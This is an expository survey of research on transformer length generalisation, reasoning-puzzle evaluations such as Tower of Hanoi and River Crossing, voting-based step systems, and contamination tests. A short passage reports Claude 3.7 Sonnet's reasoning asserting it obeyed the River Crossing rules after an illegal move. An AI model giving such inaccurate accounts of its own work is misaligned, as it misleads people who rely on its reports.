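| Task | Simple RASP-L program | Result on longer instances |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Trained up to 50, nearly perfect at 100 |
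| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | Trained up to 10, median accuracy of 50% at 60 |
| Copy a sequence with no repeated symbol | Yes | Trained up to 40, perfect at 50 |
| Sort numbers | Yes | Trained up to 35, strong at 50 |
| Copy a sequence of only two symbols | None found | Fails |
| Addition | None found | No better than chance from 5 extra tokens |
| Parity | None found | No better than chance from 5 extra tokens |

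The two copying tasks show why such small differences matter. If no symbol repeats, the model can find its last output symbol in the original and write the one that follows it. If there are only two symbols, that symbol appears in many places, so the model has to keep track of its exact position.

The researchers also changed the result by changing the format. They wrote 54 + 37 = 91 as `a5b4+a3b7>b1a9`, where the letters mark which digits belong to the same column and the answer starts with the ones. The model can then work out each carry from the column before it. In this example, 4 and 7 gave the digit 1, so there must be a carry. Most models trained on more than 40 digits solved 50-digit sums with the longest possible carry chains. With the answer in normal order, the first digit can depend on every column, and models failed on these sums until the training data included short and long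 carry chains equally often.

Writing out intermediate steps helped with parity. Models that kept a running record of "even" or "odd" mostly succeeded at length 50 once they had trained on lengths above 35. But when the task was to find the most frequent symbol, a chain of thought that seems natural to people made results worse, because writing those steps takes a more complicated program than giving the answer directly.

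One weakness of the conjecture is that RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so it is hard to prove that a task has no short program. Another doubt, raised in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), is that training may not find a short program even if one exists, because a large transformer starts training as a chaotic mixture of many computations.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turned the idea into a theorem about an idealised learner:

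```
for n = 1, 2, 3, ...:
    consider all transformers that read up to n tokens
        and are right on every input of length up to n/2
    choose one that is as simple as possible, or very nearly so
    test it on all inputs of length up to n
```

The learner favours simple transformers by penalising quantities such as the number of layers, numerical precision and attention between distant positions. Suppose that one idealised transformer of finite complexity solves the task at every length and uses positions only through a repeating pattern and through relations between nearby tokens. Then, once n is large enough, the transformer the learner chooses is correct on all inputs of length up to n. This is because the penalty leaves only a finite number of underlying procedures to choose from, and every wrong one fails on some input that the training range eventually includes.

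The theorem doesn't specify how large n must be. Real training also uses only a sample of inputs and doesn't search for the simplest network. Still, Huang and colleagues' predictions matched their experimental results on a range of tasks. To show that the theorem applies to a task, they use C-RASP, a formally defined language related to RASP-L whose programs count symbols and compare the counts.

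Parity for strings with at most 50 ones is an apparent counterexample. A C-RASP program can solve it by comparing the count with 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 50, so the theory predicts length generalisation, but transformers fail in experiments. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, explain this by the amount of training data. For parity with at most k ones, their bound on the number of training strings needed grows exponentially with k. For deciding whether a string has more than k ones, which takes only one comparison, the bound grows only polynomially. In their experiments, length generalisation was also much better on this simpler task than on parity. The bounds give an amount of data that is enough for an ideal learner, so they don't prove that parity needs that much.

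### Five objects and a fixed number of layers

Some tasks may be impossible for a transformer that answers at once, however much data it trains on. The standard example is to track the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements:

| Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap the first two | B A C D E |
| Move the last to the front | E B A C D |
| Reverse the middle three | E C A B D |

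Going through the list in order takes one step per instruction. A faster way is to combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, all at the same time, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Eight instructions take three rounds and 1,000 take ten. The number of rounds still grows with the list, while the number of layers in a transformer stays the same. If there is no fundamentally faster method, every transformer that answers immediately has a length above which it will get some lists wrong.

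Only part of this argument has been proved. Researchers have shown that, under limits on numerical precision, a transformer without written steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit can solve these problems in a fixed number of stages if each stage can count many inputs at once. Researchers have also proved that the five-object task is outside AC⁰, a weaker class whose circuits can't count in this way. But *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, April 2026) still describes the claim that the task is outside TC⁰ as a conjecture. Parity is inside TC⁰, so transformers' failures on it need a different explanation, such as the amount of training data.

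Written steps remove the limit in principle. If the model writes down the new order after each instruction, every token it writes gives it another pass through all its layers, so a longer list gets more passes. With enough written steps, a suitable transformer can carry out any computation. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) gives larger problems more passes without written steps, by running the same layers more times. Its models generalise to longer instances better than the baselines.

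A model may not learn such a procedure from short examples. Kraus and colleagues prove that, for a fixed vocabulary and an idealised learner like the one above, written steps don't extend guaranteed length generalisation beyond TC⁰. If the conjecture holds, the five-object task therefore has no such guarantee, even with a chain of thought. The learner could then still succeed at, say, twice the training length, but it will keep failing if test lengths grow fast enough relative to training lengths.

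Some researchers trace the difficulty of generalising to larger instances to two operations: copying long strings and finding the latest value of something that has changed many times. For copying, they label each item in the input with its own marker, and larger instances use more markers. For changing values, the model records each change with its old and new value. If a switch starts at 0 and the record shows three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0, the switch must now be at 1. The model can therefore find the current value by counting the changes, which transformers generalise well, instead of searching for the last one.

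Kraus and colleagues prove that length generalisation is possible for any computation, given both additions and an unlimited supply of markers. In their experiments, small transformers trained up to length 30 could do the five-object task at up to about 1.7 times that length with markers alone, and recording changes improved this further. The paper reports only the three best training runs, chosen on a validation set that included longer instances, so the results show what a good run can achieve more than what training usually produces.

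### Adding an external memory

In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) studied state space models, which compress all earlier tokens into a memory of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at each token. The fixed memory reduces the computation needed to process long texts, but it has only a limited number of possible states. Malach and colleagues proved that these models must therefore fail on large instances of any task whose number of likely answers keeps growing with instance size, even if they generate a chain of thought.

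An external memory removes this limit if the model can use it repeatedly. For arithmetic and the Tower of Hanoi, the model could move pointers through the earlier text and read one token at a time. For logical graphs, it could search the text for a name. Each node in these graphs combines one or two earlier values with "and" or "or", and the model has to compute the last one. The table compares Mamba, a state space model, with the transformer Pythia, which had the same tools:

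| Task | Trained up to | Mamba | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 5 digits | 100% at 1,000 digits | Fails to extrapolate |
| Multiplication by a one-digit number | 10 digits | 100% at 1,000 digits | 79% at 20 digits |
| Logical graph | 10 nodes | 98% at 1,000 nodes | 5% at 1,000 nodes |
| Tower of Hanoi | 8 disks | 49% at 12 disks | 100% at 8 disks, at most 5% above |

The Tower of Hanoi result looks worse partly because twelve disks take 4,095 moves, about 16 times as many as eight. If errors were independent, solving 49% of whole puzzles would mean getting about 99.98% of moves right. But addition extended to numbers 200 times as long with no measured drop in accuracy, so answer length can't be the whole explanation. Training on the Tower of Hanoi was also unstable, and 49% is the best of ten runs.

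The training examples spelled out every tool command of a correct algorithm, so the experiments show that a model can follow a procedure on instances far larger than those it was trained on, but not whether it could have found the procedure on its own. Without the tool, or with only a single use of it, models showed little or no length generalisation on addition.

Malach and colleagues also tried a task closer to ordinary programming. They trained versions of both models to fix a bug in generated programs with up to 16 functions. In one setting, the transformer did better on small programs, fixing over 90% of them. On programs larger than those in training, Mamba kept its accuracy much better than the transformer, but only when its training examples came from agents that edited and reran the code several times.

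### Reinforcement learning on generated tasks

The models in the studies above learned from worked examples. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts generated instances, a verifier scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The model doesn't need to see a correct solution, so it can train on any task with a verifier.

ArgGYM provides the clearest test above the training range. Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on levels 1 to 12 and also tested it on levels 13 to 15. They left some combinations of task and level out of training even at the lower levels:

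| Unseen instances | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 13–15 | 6.2% | 38.4% |
| Levels 1–12, untrained combinations of task and level | 15.5% | 45.2% |
| Six tasks that ask for a change to a set of arguments | 24.4% | 80.0% |
| Six tasks that ask for an analysis or a formal description | 16.4% | 26.6% |

The gain of 32 points at levels 13 to 15 is about as large as the gain over all levels, so the training carried over well. But the levels are not on a calibrated scale, and a higher level can have longer derivations, more branching and more distractors at once, so the result doesn't show which of these the model learned to handle. The result also comes from a single training run.

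Reinforcement learning requires the model to succeed at least occasionally during training. One version of a task required the model to add a preference between two premises. Only one of 2,480 answers sampled for this version during training earned a reward, and the trained model still never solved it in the tests.

Training transferred little to 13 outside benchmarks, where scores changed by between −0.8 and +5.4 percentage points. The largest gain was on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but much of it came from the model running out of tokens less often. On questions where neither version of the model ran out, the gain was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. Scores on BoardgameQA, which also has explicit rules and exceptions, rose by 1.1 points overall and by 4.4 points on its deepest problems.

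Stojanovski and colleagues used Reasoning Gym to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of tasks and test it on others. Training on algorithmic tasks raised accuracy on algebra from 23.8% to 52.9% and on geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on algebra lowered accuracy on a set of grid puzzles from 6.5% to 4.2%. Because the reward also included points for correct formatting, some of the gains may come from the verifier being able to read more of the model's answers.

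Training on generated mathematics raised the same model's score on the human-written MATH benchmark from 48.5% to 58.2%, but raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score by only 1.1 points. On GSM8K, which is also human-written, both models gained 0.5 points, less than the standard error of about 1.2.

These experiments change the task rather than the size, but Stojanovski and colleagues did vary size in one experiment, where the model spelled words backwards. One version started with three-letter words and moved to longer ones whenever it passed 70% over 20 training steps, while the other trained on all lengths from the start. The gradual version learned faster and did better in the end, even on the longest words. Both were tested on the same range of lengths they trained on, so the experiment shows that the gradual version learned more efficiently but doesn't show length generalisation.

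Broader generators may transfer better. Lacombe and colleagues cite earlier findings that training on a single planning puzzle doesn't carry over even to minor variations, so Reasoning Core randomises the rules. They have not yet tested it with reinforcement learning. When they mixed its instances into the ordinary training text of models with under 100 million parameters, the models assigned higher probability to the correct answers on an outside set of 15 reasoning tasks. However, the mixture also gave the models more text, and the study doesn't measure whether the models solve larger instances.

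### When the training data are secret

For most commercial models, nobody outside the company knows L. Reasoning Gym is a public library built for training, so a developer may have used any of its tasks at any size. When Stojanovski and colleagues moved from easy to hard settings, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini fell by 71.9% on code tasks and 33.8% on graph tasks. They suggest that models may be applying solution templates instead of robust strategies. That is possible, but the harder instances might also have been within the training range and still been difficult.

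Evaluators can use several substitutes for a known training range:

| Approach | What it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use a model with public training data | A statement about the largest instances in the data | Such models are usually far behind the best |
| Train an open model further, up to a chosen size | A comparison of each size before and after the added training | The original training may have included larger instances |
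| Invent new rules after the model's release | A claim that the exact task family is new to the model | The model may have trained on close relatives |
| Check how often large instances occur on the web | A guess about what ordinary text contained | Developers can generate their own training data |
| Compare with the sizes that the model solves reliably | A statement about how accuracy falls with size | It provides no information about the training range |

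For an open model with secret training data, further training on small instances is the most defensible option, as long as the evaluator also tests the original model at every size. Qwen3.5-4B scored 6.2% at levels 13 to 15 before its ArgGYM training, so it is unlikely that the model already had the skill it showed afterwards. How often instances appear on the web is now a poor guide to what a model has trained on, because public generators can supply millions of instances that are not on any web page.

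For a closed model, the last comparison in the table is usually the safest. An evaluator can report that a model adds 20-digit numbers almost perfectly and is right half the time at 35 digits, without assuming anything about its training. If the question and the reasoning take up only a small part of the published context window (the most text the model can process at once), untrained positions are an unlikely cause of failure. Success at 1,000 digits isn't evidence of length generalisation, since the developer may have trained the model on sums of that length.

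## What a failure on large puzzles shows

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple ran the best-known experiment with puzzles of adjustable size. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), they reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle passes a certain size, and took this as a sign of fundamental limits in how the models reason. Within the month, critics answered that the design of the test caused the failures. They were right about some of the largest puzzles, but most of their objections don't apply to the smaller sizes where the collapse begins.

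### The Apple experiment

The researchers used four puzzles:

| Puzzle | Task | Size | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | n disks | 2^n − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a row with one empty square; checkers only move forward, by sliding or by jumping over one of the other colour | n per colour | (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves |
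| River Crossing | Bring n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat; no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too | n pairs | 11 crossings for three pairs and two seats |
| Blocks World | Combine two stacks of blocks into one stack in a given order, with one spare place | n blocks | Grows roughly in proportion to n |

Each model had 25 attempts at every size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator carried out the proposed moves one by one. An answer counted as correct if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, even if a shorter solution existed.

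None of these puzzles has a random element. Tower of Hanoi has only one instance with eight disks, so all 25 attempts are at the same puzzle, and its solution may have been in the models' training data.

Shojaee and colleagues compared two reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. With thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks almost every time, but its accuracy was near zero with eight or more.

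The amount of reasoning grew with puzzle size at first, then unexpectedly shrank as puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though most replies were still well below the token limit. The decline was largest for OpenAI's o3-mini.

The researchers also tested the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping with a solution algorithm in the prompt. Accuracy collapsed at about the same sizes as before. They found this surprising, since following a method should take much less work than discovering one. The Tower of Hanoi result suggests that the models' difficulty lies in carrying out the method. The Checker Jumping result is harder to interpret because the supplied algorithm tries every legal move and backs up when it gets stuck, so a model following it step by step still has to do the search.

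### River Crossing puzzles without a solution

The original study included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that these puzzles have no solution, so the models could only score zero on them.

This is because any actor on a bank with an agent needs their own agent there too. So whenever both banks have agents, each bank holds only complete pairs. A three-seat boat can carry only one pair when going from one such arrangement to another, and it has to bring a pair back on the return trip, so moving pairs one at a time makes no progress.

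The agents must therefore cross in groups. Up to three agents can join actors who crossed earlier, which puts at most three pairs on the far bank. Then either all these agents go back, which undoes the step, or one pair returns with the boat and leaves two pairs behind. After that, all the agents still on the near bank must cross in a single trip, and the boat holds three, so the largest solvable puzzle has 2 + 3 = 5 pairs.

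With four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back. Each round trip moves one more pair across, so any number of pairs can cross. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that a puzzle with N pairs and k seats has a solution if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1.

Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with six or more pairs from a later version of their paper. They replied that the models mostly failed from three pairs on, a size that can be solved in 11 crossings. So the objection invalidates the results for the largest puzzles, but the collapse still occurs at smaller sizes. In one published example with only two pairs, the third crossing in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer leaves the first actor on the far bank with the second agent, while the first agent is still on the near bank.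 The model's reasoning nevertheless ends with the claim that no actor was ever with another agent without their own agent present.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test on solvable puzzles only, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and ten attempts per setting. The model had little trouble with two seats, or with four seats and up to 100 pairs. It did worst and used the most tokens with three seats and four or five pairs.

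As argued above, five pairs are so hard because every solution has to pass through the same narrow sequence, in which three agents cross to join their actors, one pair returns, and three agents cross again. With 100 pairs and four seats, a solver can repeat one pattern for 197 crossings. Success on 100 pairs therefore shows that the model can keep up a simple routine for a long time, but it is weak evidence that the model can search. The comparison also shows that the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty unless the number of seats stays the same.

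### Did the models run out of tokens?

Lawsen's second objection concerns the length of the answer. For the Tower of Hanoi he estimates ten tokens per move, slightly fewer than the twelve that Srivastava and colleagues assume:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
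| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10,485,750 |

With 13 or more disks, the answer can't fit in 64,000 tokens, so a failure shows nothing about the model's reasoning. The answer for 12 disks fits only if the model writes the list of moves once, but the prompt also asked for complete lists during the reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped all sizes above 12.

But the collapse began at about eight disks, where the list of moves takes up 4% of the budget. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before the limit. He suggests that they stopped on purpose, and cites a replication in which a model broke off its list by writing "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". On this view, the models also cut back their reasoning to keep the answer short.

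Some replies may well have ended this way, but a list that merely stops early contains no wrong moves, and the simulator found wrong moves. The first error typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten.

Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the token budget more directly in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models 30,000 tokens for puzzles of up to eight disks. No reply reached the limit, yet accuracy still collapsed. The length of the replies also rules out an estimate in an early draft of Lawsen's comment, which Lawsen has since corrected, that eight disks would take more than 300,000 tokens. The estimate assumed that models rewrite the whole list of moves after every move.

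### Is the collapse just many small errors?

Under the compounding-error model described earlier, a model that gets 99.9% of moves right solves 77% of puzzles with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. Plotted against the number of disks, the solve rate appears to collapse suddenly because each extra disk doubles the number of moves, even though the model is equally reliable at every move. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, propose that performance should decline gradually with complexity if a model is genuinely reasoning and abruptly if it is pattern matching. The shape of the decline on the Tower of Hanoi can't separate the two unless the evaluator takes the number of moves into account.

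The Apple results don't fit a constant error rate, though. If a model made its first error after about 45 moves on average, whatever the puzzle's size, it would solve only about half of five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. It also made its first error after more than 100 moves with ten disks, but before move 50 with 12. The risk of an error on each move therefore depends on the puzzle's size, even among the early moves.

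Shojaee and colleagues tested a related explanation, that the models fail because they choose each token partly at random. They set DeepSeek-R1's temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero. The model then scored 0% on eight disks, compared with 18.2% at the usual setting. This shows that randomness isn't the main cause, but it doesn't rule out accumulated errors, because a model that always picks its most likely token can still pick a wrong one.

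### A program instead of a list of moves

Lawsen also changed the question, asking several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy with fewer than 5,000 tokens per reply, but gives no exact figures and notes that he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

The standard program is short:

```
solve(n, start, goal, spare):
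    if n is 0:
        stop
    solve(n - 1, start, spare, goal)
    print "move disk n from start to goal"
    solve(n - 1, spare, goal, start)
```

To move three disks, the recursive Tower of Hanoi program first moves the upper two to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk, and finally moves the other two back on top of it. The same code works for any number of disks, so asking a model for a program that solves the puzzle is no harder with 15 disks than with three. The program is also in many textbooks, so a model can reproduce it from memory.

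The trial therefore shows that the models know a correct method, or at least its text, which a list of moves containing a slip can't show. It doesn't show that they can follow the method for hundreds of moves. Shojaee and colleagues make a similar point when they explain why they did not let the models run code. They compare this restriction to an exam in which students must integrate by hand, although software could do it instantly. Letting a model write and run a program is enough for someone who wants the puzzle solved, but it doesn't test how long the model can work without losing track.

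An evaluator can also keep the puzzle large and the answer short by asking about a single move. In the shortest solution, the number of the disk that moves at step m is one more than the number of times 2 divides m. The number 20,000 can be halved five times before it becomes odd, so in a 15-disk puzzle, disk 6 moves at step 20,000. A model that answers such questions correctly but fails to write out the full list of moves has a problem with the length of the answer. However, a model may know the formula without being able to solve the puzzle, which limits this test.

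### Solving the puzzle in pieces

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether long answers were the main problem by having Gemini 2.5 Pro give the solution in several short replies. They used three to ten disks, with ten attempts per size. Each request showed the current position and asked for the next few moves. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks on. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and ran into trouble at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

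Su and colleagues asked models for one move at a time. The model moved a disk by calling a function, which blocked illegal moves and returned the new position, so the model didn't have to keep track of the disks or write a long list of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1, both without long reasoning, still failed at smaller sizes than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They often returned to an earlier position and repeated the moves they had made from there.

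Each setting had only one run, so the exact sizes are uncertain. The prompt also included the full history of moves. Earlier mistakes in that history can cause new ones, as Sinha and colleagues found with running sums, so this experiment removes the need for a long answer but not the influence of past errors.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, removed the history as well. Their prompt contains the rules, the best strategy and the current position, and the model has to give one move and the resulting position. Each step is a separate call, so nothing from earlier calls can distract the model. For most models they tested, this worked better than writing the whole solution at once.

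The two puzzles were difficult in different ways. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at any step. On Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors at most steps, but with 12 or more checkers per colour it was wrong more than half the time at a few steps. These hard steps differed between models, so the puzzle alone doesn't explain why they were hard.

To find the cause, Pushkin and Abbé split each step into choosing the move and writing the new position. Most Checker Jumping errors came from writing the position, which is a row of letters. When o4-mini copied a long run of red checkers, it tended to leave one out. Transformers also had trouble copying repeated symbols in the length-generalisation experiments described earlier. On the Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, most errors came from choosing the wrong move.

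A failure on Checker Jumping may therefore be partly due to the notation. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers, but haven't tested whether this helps.

### When voting corrects errors

Asking for one step at a time also makes it possible to check each step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) presents MAKER, a system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without error. MAKER uses a separate call for each step and repeats the call until one answer leads every other by k votes. It also discards replies that show signs of unreliability.

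The effect of voting is easy to calculate if the votes are independent and there is only one wrong answer to choose from. If each vote is right with probability p, then:

```
P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 - p) / p)^k)
```

| Chance that one vote is right | Lead of 1 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 92% | 99.93% | 99.999996% |
| 40% | 40% | 23% | 6% |

Suppose every step had an error rate of 8%, the highest that Pushkin and Abbé found for o4-mini on the Tower of Hanoi. With a required lead of seven votes, the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error would be about 96%. Without voting, it would be practically zero. But if the model is wrong more often than right at some step, more votes make the result worse, as the second row shows.

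On Checker Jumping with 12 checkers per colour and 168 moves, o4-mini never completed the puzzle in single steps, and voting with a lead of three raised its success rate to only 16%.

Pushkin and Abbé therefore developed LEAD, which lets the model look ahead when the votes disagree. The model writes out the next eight steps, starting once from the current position and once from the one before it. The system counts the answers these runs give for the disputed step, and repeats the process until one answer leads by three. Looking ahead this way helps because a model may get a hard step right when it starts from an earlier position. GPT-5.2 solved the hardest step of one puzzle 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one step earlier, and every time when it started two steps earlier.

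With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 56% of attempts with 12 checkers per colour and 76% with 13. GPT-5.2 solved it in every attempt with 16 and in 80% with 17, which takes 323 moves. With 13 checkers, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per attempt, compared with 460,000 for plain single steps.

These results show that a model that fails at a task in a single long reply can still succeed at it as part of a larger system. They don't show that the model would complete the task by itself, because ordinary software splits up the work, passes on the position and counts the votes. In Pushkin and Abbé's experiments, the prompt also supplies the strategy, so the model only has to apply it reliably.

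### Newer models on the same puzzles

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on larger Blocks World puzzles. In one series, the model had to find between 4 and 220 particular blocks, each in a different tower, and stack them in a given order. It produced a valid plan for about 58% of these puzzles, including some with more than 100 target blocks. The researchers' formula for the shortest plan gives roughly 750 actions for 100 targets. LAMA, a standard planning program, failed or gave longer plans on puzzles with about 25 or more targets.

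The model produced a shortest possible plan for only 21% of the puzzles, although Bohnet and colleagues describe it as following the optimum almost perfectly. Their charts compare the lengths of valid plans with the optimum, so a plan can be close to the optimal length and still contain an unnecessary action.

The model used about 47 tokens of reasoning for each step of the shortest plan. Many failures occurred near the highest token counts, so an exhausted token budget is a plausible cause. Bohnet and colleagues also rewrote the puzzles as operations on an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks or towers. The model still solved large instances, but it began to fail at about 90 targets and failed consistently above 150. Familiar wording therefore helps, but it can't account for most of the model's success.

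Apple's version of the puzzle has room for only three stacks, so a solver has to plan where to put each block. In the version that Bohnet and colleagues used, any block can go on the table, out of the way, so the model can clear one tower after another with little search. Lawsen also pointed out that Apple's prompt asked for the shortest solution, while the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is much harder, so the models may have attempted a harder task than the one they were scored on. The prompt in the later version of the Apple paper doesn't ask for the shortest solution.

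Utsho and colleagues tested six models on nine puzzles, some with six or more levels of difficulty. On the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 passed level 4. On River Crossing, only Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro remained reliable at higher levels. GPT-5 Pro got further than the other models on Checker Jumping, though every model failed at the highest levels.

The levels aren't tied to a stated number of disks or pairs, so these results can't be matched to Apple's puzzle sizes. The published verifier for Checker Jumping also has a mistake. It accepts a jump over a checker of either colour, but the rules only allow jumps over the opposite colour, so it could pass an illegal solution.

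The newest models in these experiments date from late 2025, about a year before the best current ones, so the sizes at which they failed are a historical record. The methods for finding out why a model fails are still useful.

### Finding the cause of a failure

A score of zero on a large puzzle can have at least five causes:

| Cause | Typical sign | Control experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The instance has no solution | All models fail, and so does an exact solver | Check every instance with a solver or a proven rule, and test again on solvable instances only |
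| The token budget is too small | The reply ends at the limit | Calculate the length of the shortest answer, then repeat the test with a larger budget |
| The model stops early | The moves are correct so far, and the reply ends well below the limit | Ask the model to continue from its last position, or require every move explicitly |
| The model makes slips in execution | A wrong move or a wrongly copied position appears in a list that is otherwise correct | Supply the method and test each step separately, always starting from a correct position |
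| The model doesn't find a method | It fails even when the answer is short | Compare results with and without a supplied method, at a size where the model executes single steps reliably |

Examining a model's reasoning on a puzzle is useful only if the puzzle has a solution and the answer fits within the output budget. Researchers can check both before the model sees the puzzle.

The first two causes cannot explain the failures on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. Early stopping may explain some replies, but not those with a wrong move at step 40. The program trial suggests that the models have learned the method, and supplying it didn't help. The most likely main cause is therefore errors in execution, which include failing to choose the move that the method prescribes. River Crossing with three pairs takes only 11 crossings, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke the rules even with two pairs,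 so a failure to search or to check the rules is a more plausible cause than the length of the answer. The Apple study did not supply a method for this puzzle, so it lacks the comparison that would settle the cause.

Some controls remove more than one cause at once. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues split the Tower of Hanoi into several requests, they removed the long answer, but a mistake in one request still spoiled all the later ones. Their result is evidence against the budget and early stopping as the main causes, but doesn't rule out slips. To measure slips, an evaluator has to start every step from a correct position, as Pushkin and Abbé did when they estimated the error rate of each step. These error rates exclude the effect of the model's own earlier mistakes, which an evaluator can measure by comparing the error rates with the results of complete attempts.

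The last cause is the hardest to test with famous puzzles, because a model can recite a method that it could not have found itself. A puzzle with new rules is a better control. The evaluator can ask the model for a program that solves the puzzle and run it on many sizes. If the program works on all of them but the model's own list of moves fails, the model has found a method but can't carry it out at that length. If the program fails even on small instances, the programming may be the problem, so the evaluator should also test whether the model can write a correct program from a supplied method.

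## Using fresh instances to detect memorised test questions

To check whether a model has memorised published test questions, evaluators compare its accuracy on them with its accuracy on fresh instances of the same kind and difficulty. Reliably higher accuracy on the published questions is evidence of memorisation. The test works without access to the training data, but it needs enough questions to rule out chance, and the fresh questions must be no harder than the published ones.

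### How many questions the test needs

If a model's accuracy is about p, the number of different questions needed in each set to detect a gap of size d is roughly:

```
n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)^2 / d^2
```

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. At 70% accuracy, detecting a five-point gap takes 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 7.84 / 0.0025, or about 1,300 questions in each set. Detecting a ten-point gap takes about 330, and a two-point gap about 8,200.

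A generator can supply any number of fresh questions, but the published set has a fixed size. Even with unlimited fresh questions, detecting a five-point accuracy gap between the two sets with 80% power takes about 660 published questions. With only 100, the smallest gap the test can detect at that power is about 13 points.

An evaluator needs fewer questions if every fresh question is a variant of a published one, because comparing results pair by pair removes much of the noise from some questions being harder than others. For example, if a model gets both questions right or both wrong in 85% of pairs, detecting a five-point gap in accuracy between the published and fresh questions takes only about 460 pairs.

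### Counting distinct instances

A new seed doesn't always produce a new question. There are 90 two-digit numbers, so two-digit addition has 90 × 90 = 8,100 problems, counting 47 + 85 and 85 + 47 separately. A published set of 1,300 and a random fresh set of 1,300 would share about 209 problems. Ten-digit addition has 8.1 × 10^19 problems. Even if a model had trained on a trillion of them, the chance that a random new problem was one of those would be about 1 in 81 million.

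The standard Tower of Hanoi has one instance for each number of disks, so a new seed produces the same puzzle. Renaming the pegs changes the text but not the moves. An evaluator can get different puzzles by starting from other positions. Each disk can be on any of three pegs, so eight disks have 3^8 = 6,561 legal positions.

Srivastava and colleagues state that every task in BeyondBench has more than 10^15 instances, which would make exact repeats of training questions very unlikely. But their formula counts combinations of settings and seeds, and two seeds can produce the same instance. For the Tower of Hanoi, they report more than 10^18 instances, with 3 to 12 disks, random starting positions and peg names from 26 letters. There are 797,148 starting positions across these sizes and 15,600 ways to name three pegs, which gives about 1.2 × 10^10 puzzles with a fixed goal. Allowing any goal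 position raises this to about 5 × 10^15. Exact repeats would still be rare, but many of these puzzles differ only in their peg names.

The argument also covers only exact copies of test questions. Srivastava and colleagues regard learning a general strategy from similar problems as genuine learning. They used seed 42 in all their experiments and released the code, so anyone can recreate the questions. Future tests therefore need other seeds.

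They tested 101 models, with 1,000 instances per task variation for open models and 100 for commercial ones:

| Model | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, including tool use | 97.3% | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.3% | 75.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.4% | 77.3% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80.5% | 46.2% | 33.4% |

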